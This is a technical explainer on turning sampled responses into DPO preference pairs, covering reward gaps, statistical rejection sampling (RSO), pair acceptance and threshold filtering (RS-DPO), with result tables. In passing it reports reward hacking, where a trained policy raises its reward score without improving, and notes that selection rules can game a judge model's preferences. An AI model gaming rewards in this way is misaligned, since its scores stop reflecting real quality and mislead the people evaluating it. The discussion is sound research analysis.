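# Building preference pairs by rejection sampling with a reward model: selection rules, reward gaps and errors

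## How sampled responses become preference pairs

To build a chat model, developers first train a language model to continue text, then fine-tune it on example answers so that it replies to questions, and then train it to give replies that people prefer. This last stage often uses *preference pairs*. Each pair consists of a prompt with one response marked "chosen" and another marked "rejected". Training on the pair raises the model's probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

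Human labellers can produce such pairs, but they are expensive, so many teams use models instead. The model under training answers each prompt k times, a second model scores the k answers, and a fixed rule picks two of them. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, describes a current version of this method. The developers sampled four responses per prompt and scored them with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They paired a highest-scoring response with a lowest-scoring one, or with two in some cases of tied scores, and dropped prompts where the scores were too close together. Published recipes differ in how many responses are sampled, which two are chosen and how large the score difference must be.

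### From comparisons to scores

The *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. The *SFT model* is the policy after supervised fine-tuning on example answers and before any preference training. Developers usually sample the k responses from the SFT model and keep a frozen copy of it as the *reference model*, π_ref, to measure how far the policy has moved.

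The scores usually come from a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number r(x, y). Developers typically make one by adding a small output layer to a language model and fitting it to human or AI comparisons. The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

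The left side is the probability that a judge prefers the first response. The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the judge preferred (w for "winning") and y_l is the other response (l for "losing").

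The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, so two responses that each score 2.9 on different prompts may not be equally good. For two responses to the same prompt, the *reward gap* is the chosen one's score minus the rejected one's, and it can be interpreted as log-odds. Marks from a judge model that grades answers on a fixed scale can't be interpreted this way, though developers subtract them in the same way. The reward gap estimates, with some error, the *true gap*, which is the difference in actual quality.

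### The DPO loss

Preference training has a standard objective, which rewards high scores and charges for distance from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. The parameter β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

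The usual way to pursue this objective was reinforcement learning, typically with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples new responses throughout training and keeps several models in memory. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it. Their argument starts from the known solution to the objective:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

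The best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward. At β = 1, a response that scores one point above another gains a factor of 2.7 on it. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. The normalising term Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But the equation also runs backwards and gives the reward in terms of the policy, r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Put that into the Bradley-Terry formula, where only differences count, and Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on a fixed set of pairs, *direct preference optimization* (DPO):

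$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)\big]\Big), \qquad \ell(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Here N is the number of preference pairs, y_w and y_l are now the chosen and rejected responses, and π_θ is the policy with trainable parameters θ. The log-ratio ℓ(y) measures how much more probable a response has become since the start of training. The expression inside σ is the *implicit gap*, the reward gap that the policy's own probabilities define.

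At the first step, the policy equals the reference model, so the implicit gap is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β = 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected response by 15, the implicit gap becomes 0.1 × (5 + 15) = 2 and the loss drops to 0.13. The gradient also shrinks, because DPO weights each pair by σ(−implicit gap). This weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12, so pairs that the policy already separates by a wide gap contribute little to the update.

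The loss is also 0.13 if the chosen response's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected one's falls by 30. The formula doesn't require the chosen response to become more likely, and Lambert reports that both probabilities often fall in practice.

The DPO loss also leaves out the reward model's scores. Once a rule has picked two responses, DPO uses only their order, so a pair with a reward gap of 0.8 starts training with the same weight as a pair with a gap of 5.3. The size of the gap can therefore affect training only through the selection of pairs, although several variants of DPO add it back into the loss. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning now slightly outperforms DPO in controlled comparisons, but developers of leading models still use DPO and its relatives extensively because they are simple to run.

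### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

Statisticians and language-model developers use the term "rejection sampling" for different procedures. Statisticians use it to draw from a distribution that they cannot sample directly. They draw from an easier distribution and keep each draw with a probability that is higher where the target distribution is denser relative to the easier one. The draws they keep follow the target distribution. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) credits the general idea to John von Neumann in 1951.

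In work on language models, "rejection sampling" usually means sampling k responses, scoring them, and keeping the best one or the best few. Unlike statistical rejection sampling, this has no random acceptance step and no target distribution that the kept responses provably follow. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) pointed out the difference in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* and built a method on the statistical version, in which keeping only the top scorers is the limiting case as β approaches zero.

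Early pipelines fine-tuned the model on only the best response to each prompt. *RAFT* (2023) describes the simplest version, which samples k responses per prompt, fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest reward, and repeats with the improved model. Meta's developers did the same for their chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). This was their only method of preference training for the first several rounds, and they later added PPO on top. They sampled only from their largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller ones on its selected answers. At first, each round used only samples from the previous round. After the third version of the model got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems, the developers began to mix in top-scoring samples from all earlier rounds.

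"Best" can mean best for each prompt or best overall. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored responses to each. Taking the top response per prompt yields one training example for every prompt, whereas taking the five highest scores overall yields two for the third prompt and none for the fifth. The second option compares scores across prompts, which the Bradley-Terry fit does not justify. Preference pairs avoid this problem because both responses answer the same prompt.

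### What a rejected response adds

Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) objected in *RS-DPO* that fine-tuning on only the best of k responses discards the other k − 1 and any information in their reward scores. In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and sixteen responses per prompt, fine-tuning on the best response did worse than DPO on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scored responses. They also suspected that the single round of fine-tuning had caused overfitting, so the comparison does not establish that including the rejected response caused the difference.

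Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied the cause more directly. They sorted training methods by whether they contain a "negative gradient", a term that pushes down the probability of certain responses. DPO and PPO have this term, but imitating the best of k responses only raises the probability of good responses, so bad ones become less likely only as a side effect. Across toy problems, synthetic language tasks and full-scale fine-tuning, methods with a negative gradient or fresh samples from the policy generally beat methods with neither. The advantage was largest when the reference model seldom produced the high-reward responses. Plain imitation could do well when the reference model already favoured them.

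Later work puts a limit on this. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l. It is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the two distributions coincide, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the policy learns nothing. If β = 1 and the rejected responses are ordinary samples from the reference model, the formula reduces to π_w, the distribution targeted by imitating the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues found that varying the quality of the rejected responses hardly changed performance when the chosen ones were fixed. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the rejected ones fixed consistently helped.

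These findings are compatible, since Tajwar and colleagues asked whether pushing the model away from bad responses helps at all, and Pan and colleagues asked how bad the rejected response should be. But they complicate experiments on selection rules. Sampling more responses and pairing the highest-scored with the lowest-scored both widens the gap and improves the chosen response, and Pan and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of wide gaps to the better chosen response. Rejected responses can also do harm. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue that rejected responses tend to dominate the loss, which is one explanation for why chosen responses can fail to gain probability, and propose a variant that bounds the influence of rejected responses.

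Developers also choose which models to sample responses from. Data is *on-policy* when it comes from the model being trained or a very recent version of it, though Lambert notes that in preference tuning the term often includes data from other models in the same family. The k responses sampled from the SFT model meet this looser definition at the start of training but move away from it as the policy changes. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, developers instead took the chosen responses from an outside model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model in the same outside family with 0.6 billion, on the theory that the contrast between the responses matters more than which model wrote them.

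### Eight responses and their gaps

Suppose a policy answers one prompt eight times and a reward model gives the answers these scores:

2.9, 2.1, 1.6, 1.2, 0.9, 0.4, −0.3, −2.4

Eight responses make 28 possible pairs. The *best-vs-worst* rule picks the highest-scoring response (2.9) as chosen and the lowest-scoring (−2.4) as rejected, for a reward gap of 5.3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a 99.5% chance that a judge prefers the chosen response. Much of the gap comes from one unusually poor answer. Without it, the rule would have paired 2.9 with −0.3, for a gap of 3.2.

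The *best-vs-random* rule also chooses the response scored 2.9 but draws the rejected response at random from the other seven. If it draws the one scored 1.2, the gap is 1.7 and the Bradley-Terry probability is 85%. The gap averages 2.4 over all seven draws. One time in seven, the rejected response is the runner-up at 2.1, which gives a gap of 0.8 and a probability of 69%, and DPO then trains the model against the second-best response in the set. When Khaki and colleagues tried this rule, it did not improve on the SFT model on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability. They suggest such draws as an explanation, since rejecting a good response can make training noisy.

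The gap also depends on k. For independent, normally distributed scores, the expected gaps in standard deviations are as follows.

| Responses sampled (k) | Best-vs-worst | Best-vs-random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 1.63 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 1.88 |
| 200 | 5.49 | 2.76 |

With two responses, the rules select the same pair. As k increases beyond two, the best-vs-worst gap grows fastest because both of its ends move outward. Even so, it grows slowly. Going from 16 samples to 200 takes more than twelve times the computation and adds about two standard deviations to the gap. The eight scores above have a standard deviation of about 1.6, so their gap of 5.3 is 3.3 standard deviations, somewhat wider than the expected 2.85.

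Real reward scores need not follow a normal distribution, but *Llama 2* shows the same pattern. It plots the maximum and median reward for up to 100 samples per prompt, and the maximum keeps rising while the median stays flat. The spread of the scores matters as much as their number, and developers can increase it by raising the sampling temperature, which makes less likely words more frequent. *Llama 2* reports that the best temperature changed during training. For a model that had already been through preference training, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 with 10 to 100 samples.

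### How experiments measure the result

Most comparisons of selection rules rely on benchmarks judged by another language model, originally GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics, and the judge scores each reply from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval reports the percentage of instructions for which the judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline model's. AlpacaEval 2 also reports a *length-controlled win rate*, which adjusts for response length because such judges tend to favour long responses. Khaki and colleagues cite figures showing that GPT-4's judgements on MT-Bench agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, so a selection rule could still raise scores by matching the judge's preferences where they differ from people's.

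## Sampling from the estimated best policy: RSO

Many well-known training pipelines use rejection sampling, but Lambert notes that there is no standard account of why it works so well. Liu and colleagues at Google derived a selection rule from the KL-penalised objective. Their method, Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO), uses the reward model to keep responses that the best policy would plausibly have generated, and forms preference pairs from those rather than from the best and worst of k responses.

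### Why the source of the pairs matters

The Bradley-Terry formula applies to any two responses, whichever model wrote them, so the DPO loss does not determine where the pairs should come from. The original DPO experiments used existing human-labelled pairs, which other models had written. Liu and colleagues object that the loss estimates a distribution, the best policy π\*, and that the natural data for this are samples from π\* itself. Nobody can sample from π\* directly because the true reward is unknown, but a reward model can estimate that reward. They also argue that comparing two responses is easier to learn than writing a good one. If so, a reward model fitted to a fixed set of human comparisons can give useful labels on new responses.

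The RSO paper also says that DPO gives a proper maximum-likelihood estimate only if the pairs come from π\*, but the argument for sampling from π\* doesn't need this claim. With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, the DPO loss has the same minimiser for any source that covers all possible responses. Real datasets, though, cover very few of them. Pan and colleagues prove that if a high-quality response lies outside the distribution that supplied the pairs, the DPO loss gives the policy no signal to move towards it.

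*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a more specific reason to sample near π\*. An error in the learned preference between two responses does more harm when the best policy is likely to generate one of them and the current policy is likely to generate the other. The same reasoning favours fresh samples from the policy as it changes, but RSO collects all its samples before preference training begins.

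### The acceptance rule

Statistical rejection sampling turns draws from the SFT model, π_ref, into draws from π_r, the best policy according to the reward model r. It accepts a response y with probability π_r(y|x) / (M π_ref(y|x)), where M is the smallest constant that keeps this ratio at or below 1 for every response. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy reweights π_ref by exponentiated reward, so

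$$\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The right side is largest for the response with the highest reward, r_max, so M = exp(r_max/β)/Z(x). When we divide by M, the incomputable Z(x) cancels:

$$P(\text{accept } y) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\Big)$$

The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the response if the number is below this value. The chance that the SFT model writes y and the program then accepts it is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), which is π_r up to a constant. The rule depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry rewards does not affect it.

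In practice r_max is the highest score among the sampled responses, since nobody knows the highest possible score. The program goes through the pool, removes each response it accepts, recomputes r_max over the rest and repeats until it has enough. The top remaining response always has an acceptance probability of 1, so every complete pass accepts at least one.

For the eight scores used as an example earlier, the first pass has these acceptance probabilities:

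| Score | β = 0.05 | β = 0.5 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.1 | <0.001 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| 1.6 | <0.001 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| 1.2 | <0.001 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | <0.001 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | <0.001 | 0.007 | 0.61 |
| −0.3 | <0.001 | 0.002 | 0.53 |
| −2.4 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.35 |

At β = 0.5, a pass accepts 1.3 responses on average, and about 70% of the time it accepts only the top one. If a developer wants a single pair, RSO will most likely pair the top response with the one scored 2.1, for a reward gap of 0.8. Best-vs-worst would pair the top response with the one scored −2.4, for a gap of 5.3. RSO almost never accepts the response scored −2.4, because the estimated best policy would almost never generate it. RSO has no threshold on the reward gap, and at moderate β many of its pairs consist of good responses with similar rewards.

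### β as trust in the reward model

As β approaches zero, each pass accepts only the highest-scoring response that remains. Selecting eight of 64 samples then returns the eight with the highest scores, as in the version of rejection sampling in *Llama 2* that keeps the best few. As β grows, every acceptance probability approaches 1 and the procedure returns ordinary samples from the SFT model.

Liu and colleagues interpret β as how much the developer trusts the reward model. At β = 0.5, a response that scores two points below the top has a 2% chance of acceptance. This is sensible if a two-point gap reliably indicates a worse answer. If the reward model often makes errors of that size, the rule rejects good responses and keeps overrated ones. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend a small β when the reward model is accurate and robust and a larger one otherwise, and in practice they choose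 it by validation.

The RSO paper tested β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on a summarisation task, and 0.5 gave the best result. But it measured the results with the same reward model that had selected the responses. These scores can't show harm from trusting the reward model too much, so the lower scores at β = 0 need another explanation. Setting β to 0 selects the eight top-scoring responses, which may be too similar for their pairs to teach the policy much, though the experiment did not test this.

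The experiments also depart from the derivation in how they set the loss coefficient. In DPO, this coefficient is the β in the objective. Liu and colleagues set it separately, as γ, and got the best results with γ = 0.05. By DPO's algebra, training with that coefficient targets the best policy for β = 0.05, which is far more concentrated on high-scoring responses than the β = 0.5 policy that supplied the pairs. The pairs therefore come from a distribution between the SFT model and the target policy.

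### Experiments on summaries and dialogue

Liu and colleagues used Reddit TL;DR, where the model summarises forum posts, and the helpfulness part of AnthropicHH, where it continues a conversation as an assistant. The policy was T5-large (770 million parameters), and the reward model was an 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL trained as a pairwise ranker. The ranker takes a prompt with two responses and outputs the probability that the first is better. To score a single response, they compared it with a baseline response drawn at random from the SFT model and converted the win probability to log-odds. On held-out human comparisons, the ranker picked the preferred response 73% of the time for TL;DR and 70% for AnthropicHH.

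The SFT model generated 64 responses per prompt, the acceptance rule with β = 0.5 kept eight, and the ranker labelled pairs of them. The quota of eight weakens the selection. If the 64 scores were normally distributed with the same spread as those in the example, one pass would accept only two or three on average, and later passes, with a lower r_max, would fill the remaining places. Liu and colleagues report that sampling and ranking took less than 10% of the total training time.

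They compared RSO pairs with two alternatives, the original human-labelled pairs and pairs of plain SFT samples labelled by the ranker. Three automatic measures gave each policy's win rate against the reference answers in the dataset. One was the ranker itself. Another was a "gold" reward model built on PaLM 2-S, a Google language model. The last was a larger model, PaLM 2-L, which judged responses after seeing a few worked examples. Human raters also chose the best of three responses and graded each from 1 to 5. With the DPO loss, the results were:

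| Task | Source of pairs | Ranker | Gold model | PaLM 2-L judge | Raters' choice | Raters' grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Human-labelled | 84.4% | 76.1% | 67.7% | 21% | 3.84 |
| TL;DR | Plain SFT samples | 88.6% | 78.1% | 69.0% | 10% | 3.74 |
| TL;DR | RSO | 92.4% | 82.2% | 71.9% | 48% | 4.02 |
| AnthropicHH | Human-labelled | 51.6% | 36.1% | 24.0% | 15% | 3.04 |
| AnthropicHH | Plain SFT samples | 85.1% | 58.7% | 39.6% | 22% | 3.21 |
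| AnthropicHH | RSO | 86.9% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 31% | 3.37 |

RSO scored highest on every measure, and it also led on the automatic measures with two other loss functions. But its advantage over DPO on human-labelled pairs combines the effects of using the model's own samples, labelling them with the ranker, and selecting them with the acceptance rule. On AnthropicHH, switching to plain SFT samples labelled by the ranker raised the win rate according to the judge by almost 16 points, and the acceptance rule added another 1.4. On TL;DR, the switch added 1.3 points and the acceptance rule added another 2.8.

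The pattern changed when Liu and colleagues trained a larger policy, with 11 billion parameters. The acceptance rule raised the policy's win rate, as scored by the judge, by 0.4 points on TL;DR and 3.5 on AnthropicHH. On TL;DR, the policy trained on human-labelled pairs already won 85% of comparisons, which left less room for improvement.

### Tournaments and first-round pairs

Eight accepted responses can form pairs in several ways. In *first-round ranking*, the program splits them into four pairs and the ranker labels each pair. In *tournament ranking*, the four winners then form two more pairs, and the winners of those form a final pair, which makes seven pairs in total. The overall winner is the chosen response in three of the seven, so tournament ranking gives more weight to the responses the ranker scores highest.

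Liu and colleagues tested both methods on TL;DR with different pools of responses:

| Pool of responses | Ranker, first round | Ranker, tournament | Judge, first round | Judge, tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 plain SFT samples | 88.6% | 90.7% | 68.5% | 68.6% |
| 64 plain SFT samples | 88.9% | 91.1% | 68.8% | 71.1% |
| 8 RSO samples | 92.4% | 93.4% | 71.9% | 71.7% |

A tournament raised the win rate measured by the ranker for every pool. For the RSO samples, which the ranker had already selected once, the win rate measured by the judge did not rise. A tournament among 64 plain samples came within a point of RSO on the judge's measure, so selecting good responses from a large pool may matter more than the exact acceptance formula.

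Differences of half a point mean little here. The policy trained on eight plain samples with first-round ranking appears to be the same one as in the main comparison, and it has the same ranker win rate, but the judge scores it at 69.0% there and 68.5% here.

### Where the human raters disagreed

The TL;DR results are a reason for caution about automatic measures. The ranker, the gold model and the judge all rated the policy trained on plain SFT samples labelled by the ranker above the one trained on human-labelled pairs, but human raters chose the first 10% of the time and the second 21% of the time. The same reversal appeared with a second loss function, at 11% against 21%.

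Part of this could come from how the raters voted. They saw all three responses together and picked one, so if the two policies trained on ranker labels wrote similar summaries, RSO may have taken votes from the other. The separate grades don't have this problem and show the same order, 3.74 against 3.84. But that difference is small, and on AnthropicHH the raters agreed with the automatic measures. Liu and colleagues emphasise RSO's lead among the raters and do not discuss the reversal.

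The gold model's agreement with the ranker is weak evidence because Liu and colleagues trained both on the same human comparisons. If the raters had a systematic preference, or if some feature of the text happened to correlate with their choices, both models could learn it. The gold model also wasn't much more accurate than the ranker, at 76% on TL;DR and 70% on AnthropicHH.

Liu and colleagues also tested RSO with the hinge loss from SLiC, a method that predates DPO. This loss stops changing the policy for a pair once the two responses are far enough apart. On RSO samples for TL;DR, it produced a higher win rate than the DPO loss according to both the ranker (93.4% against 92.4%) and the gold model (84.4% against 82.2%). With PaLM 2-L as the judge, the DPO loss had the higher win rate, 71.9% against 69.3%. Liu and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to reward hacking, in which a policy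 raises its score without improving. The gold model's scores did not reveal this. The judge was a better check and had a different training history, but its results also did not show the reversal that the human raters found.

### Later tests of RSO

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, tested RSO in a setting where a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model defined quality. The gold model labelled all the original training pairs and graded the final policies, which had 3 billion parameters. RSO had to learn its own reward model from those labels. On the gold model's scale, the SFT model scored 0.27, DPO 2.15 and RSO 2.25. GPT-4 compared RSO with DPO on 100 prompts and preferred RSO on 36 and DPO on 30, with 34 ties. RSO's improvement over DPO is in the expected direction but small. Xiong and colleagues also used the gold model to choose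 DPO's best checkpoint, which gave DPO some advantage.

They suspected that the acceptance rule rejected too many responses. If a typical response scores one point below the best and β is 0.1, the acceptance probability is exp(−10), or about 0.00005. The rule should then accept almost nothing from a pool of 64 responses, so a fixed quota forces the program to keep responses that don't follow the target distribution. Their *multi-step RSO* starts with a large β and lowers it in stages, so that each stage samples from a distribution close to its target. With enough stages, each stage's acceptance rate stays above 37%. This version scored 2.59, though it also had several rounds of training, which may account for some of the gain.

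RSO did less well against a stronger baseline in *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024), which tested components of many DPO variants on Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct. The baseline already used on-policy pairs, each made of the best and worst of five responses. Rewards are more spread out for some prompts than for others, so a single β selects more strictly on some prompts. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced the reward with the response's percentile rank P among the samples and accepted each response with probability exp((P − 1)/τ), where τ plays the role of β. They then paired the best and worst of the accepted responses.

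Adding RSO raised the average of four AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 0.09 percentage points. The length-controlled win rate with GPT-4 as judge rose from 41.9% to 42.9%, which could be due to chance given the reported standard error of 0.8. When the loss also adjusted for response length, adding RSO lowered the average by 0.93 points, and Zhao and colleagues left it out of their final recipe. Their test changed both the acceptance formula and the pairing, so it doesn't show how the original method would have done. But the results suggest that much of RSO's early advantage came from using the policy's own responses instead of other models', which best-vs-worst also does.

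### Accepting pairs instead of responses

*Ada-RS* (Ge, Li and colleagues, February 2026) later applied probabilistic acceptance to whole pairs. The team, at PayPal, wanted a shopping assistant to stop writing out its reasoning before handling simple requests. For each request, a model wrote three responses with reasoning and three without. The reward was 1 for a correct call to the shop's software and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for each sentence of reasoning. The penalty grew with the share of the six responses that were correct, so it was larger on easy requests.

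For a pair with reward gap Δ, the rule is

$$P(\text{accept pair}) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{\Delta - \Delta_{\max}}{\beta_{\mathrm{rs}}}\Big)$$

where Δ_max is the widest gap among the pairs for that prompt and β_rs controls how strict the selection is. The published pseudocode subtracts scores in the order in which the responses are listed, so some gaps come out negative. The rule makes most sense if Δ is the higher score minus the lower.

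Read that way, the rule acts as a soft threshold on the reward gap, set separately for each prompt, and has nearly the opposite effect to RSO. With the eight example scores and β_rs = 0.5, it always accepts the pair of 2.9 and −2.4. It accepts 2.1 with −2.4 with probability 0.20, and 2.9 with 2.1, the most likely pair under RSO, with probability of about 0.0001. As β_rs approaches zero, it accepts only the pair with the widest gap, which is the same as best-vs-worst selection.

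Ge and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 120,000 candidate pairs and tested it on 2,510 calls in simulated conversations:

| β_rs | Pairs accepted | Correct calls | Average output tokens | Responses with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 84.1% | 237 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 86.3% | 233 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 89.2% | 88 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 23% | 89.7% | 85 | 17% |
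| about 0 | 10% | 90.0% | 87 | 13% |

At β_rs = 0.1, the model wrote up to 80% fewer tokens than with standard methods and rarely wrote out its reasoning. These results depended on an extra loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. Without that term, 63.8% of calls were correct under the same selection rule, and the model wrote out its reasoning every time.

The table gives little support for keeping the selection random. Accuracy with β_rs near zero, which used only a tenth of the pairs, was as high as at 0.1 or 0.01. This would follow from Liu and colleagues' interpretation of β, because the reward came from checking a call against a known answer and counting sentences. It therefore contained far less error than a ranker that disagrees with people more than a quarter of the time.

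## Keeping every pair above a reward-gap threshold: RS-DPO

Khaki and colleagues at Amazon published a simpler way to filter pairs in 2024, two years before Ada-RS. Their method, RS-DPO, forms every possible pair from a prompt's responses and keeps those whose reward gap exceeds a fixed threshold. "RS" stands for rejection sampling, which here means discarding the pairs with small gaps.

The SFT model generates k = 16 responses to each prompt, which make 120 pairs, and the reward model scores each response. RS-DPO divides each pair's reward gap by a constant τ, applies the sigmoid function and keeps the pair if the result exceeds a threshold η. DPO then trains the policy on all the pairs kept, so a prompt may contribute dozens of pairs or none.

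Sixteen scores are enough to label all 120 pairs, because each label only requires subtracting one score from another. Human comparisons cost more as the number of pairs grows. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes two common practices for human data, labelling one pair per prompt or labelling all of them, and proposes choosing a limited set of informative pairs from a larger pool. With a reward model, extra pairs mainly add training time.

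### η and τ are one setting

Khaki and colleagues treat η and τ as separate settings and run an experiment on each. But the sigmoid function always increases, so the rule can be rewritten as a threshold on the raw gap:

$$\sigma\!\Big(\frac{\text{gap}}{\tau}\Big) > \eta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \text{gap} > \tau \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

τ and η affect selection only through the product on the right. At τ = 1, the tested η values of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 correspond to raw gaps of 1.39, 1.73 and 2.20. Lowering τ to 0.8 with η at 0.85 also gives a threshold of 1.39, so it selects the same pairs as η = 0.80 with τ = 1.

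When τ = 1, the Bradley-Terry formula also lets us read η as a preference probability, so η = 0.85 keeps the pairs for which the reward model predicts that a judge would prefer the chosen response more than 85% of the time. At any other τ, η can't be read this way unless τ corrects for a reward model whose gaps are too wide or too narrow.

### Twelve pairs from eight responses

Of the 28 pairs from the eight example scores (2.9, 2.1, 1.6, 1.2, 0.9, 0.4, −0.3 and −2.4), 12 have a gap above 1.73. The response scored −2.4 is the rejected one in seven of these, once against each of the others, so only five pairs would remain without it. The top response is the chosen one in four of the 12.

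DPO therefore trains against the worst response seven times per pass through the data. If that response has an unusual flaw, such as being cut off mid-sentence, more than half of this prompt's training signal goes toward avoiding a flaw that the policy may rarely produce.

The threshold also changes how much each prompt counts. DPO averages its loss over pairs, so a prompt with twelve pairs has twelve times the weight of a prompt with one. If all eight scores were half as far apart, four pairs would pass the threshold, and if they were a quarter as far apart, none would. RS-DPO therefore gives more weight than best-vs-worst to prompts on which the policy's answers vary most in score. These may be the prompts on which the policy has most to learn, or those on which the reward model is least stable.

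A gap threshold ignores the quality of the chosen response. In the example, it keeps the pair of the two worst responses, −0.3 and −2.4, because their gap is 2.1, but discards the pair of 2.9 and 1.2 because their gap is only 1.7. *AIR* (2025) tested whether this matters by sorting pairs by the chosen response's score while holding the distribution of gaps constant. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or more gave results 9.35 points higher overall than training on those where it scored 6 or less. High scores may partly reflect easier prompts, but the result fits Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen response matters most.

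In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built pairs for a model that answers questions about images. They combined a gap threshold with limits on response quality and on the number of pairs. A judge model marked each response against a checklist written for that question. The chosen response had to satisfy nearly all the essential items, and the rejected one had to have a definite flaw. For each question, they kept up to four pairs with the widest gaps and used each response at most twice.

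With a threshold of 1.73, applying the two numerical limits to the example in order of gap would leave four pairs, each combining one of the two best responses with one of the two worst. Yu and colleagues report that their full method raised the average over three benchmarks from 81.1 to 82.7, while selecting pairs by whether the final answer was correct lowered it to 75.8. They did not test the limits separately.

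### Results with two reward models

Khaki and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 9,000 conversations from Open Assistant, a volunteer-written dataset, to get their SFT model. They took 10,300 prompts, many of them multi-turn conversations, from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (called AnthropicHH above). They took another 12,193 from WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers.

Both reward models had 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture. The "broad" one was trained on six datasets, including HH-RLHF and WebGPT, and the "narrow" one only on WebGPT. The benchmarks were MT-Bench and 300 questions from the original AlpacaEval, which counts wins against an older OpenAI model without adjusting for length.

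On HH-RLHF, with the broad reward model, the results were:

| Method | Training examples | Share of all possible pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | – | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the best response | 10,300 | – | 4.84 | 60.2% |
| PPO | – | – | 5.22 | 69.2% |
| DPO, original human-labelled pairs | 10,300 | – | 5.26 | 65.3% |
| DPO, best-vs-random | 10,300 | 0.8% | 5.07 | 70.0% |
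| DPO, best-vs-worst | 10,300 | 0.8% | 5.34 | 72.5% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.90 | 12,795 | 1.0% | 5.44 | 73.8% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.85 | 32,640 | 2.6% | 5.49 | 74.2% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.80 | 63,938 | 5.2% | 5.36 | 79.7% |

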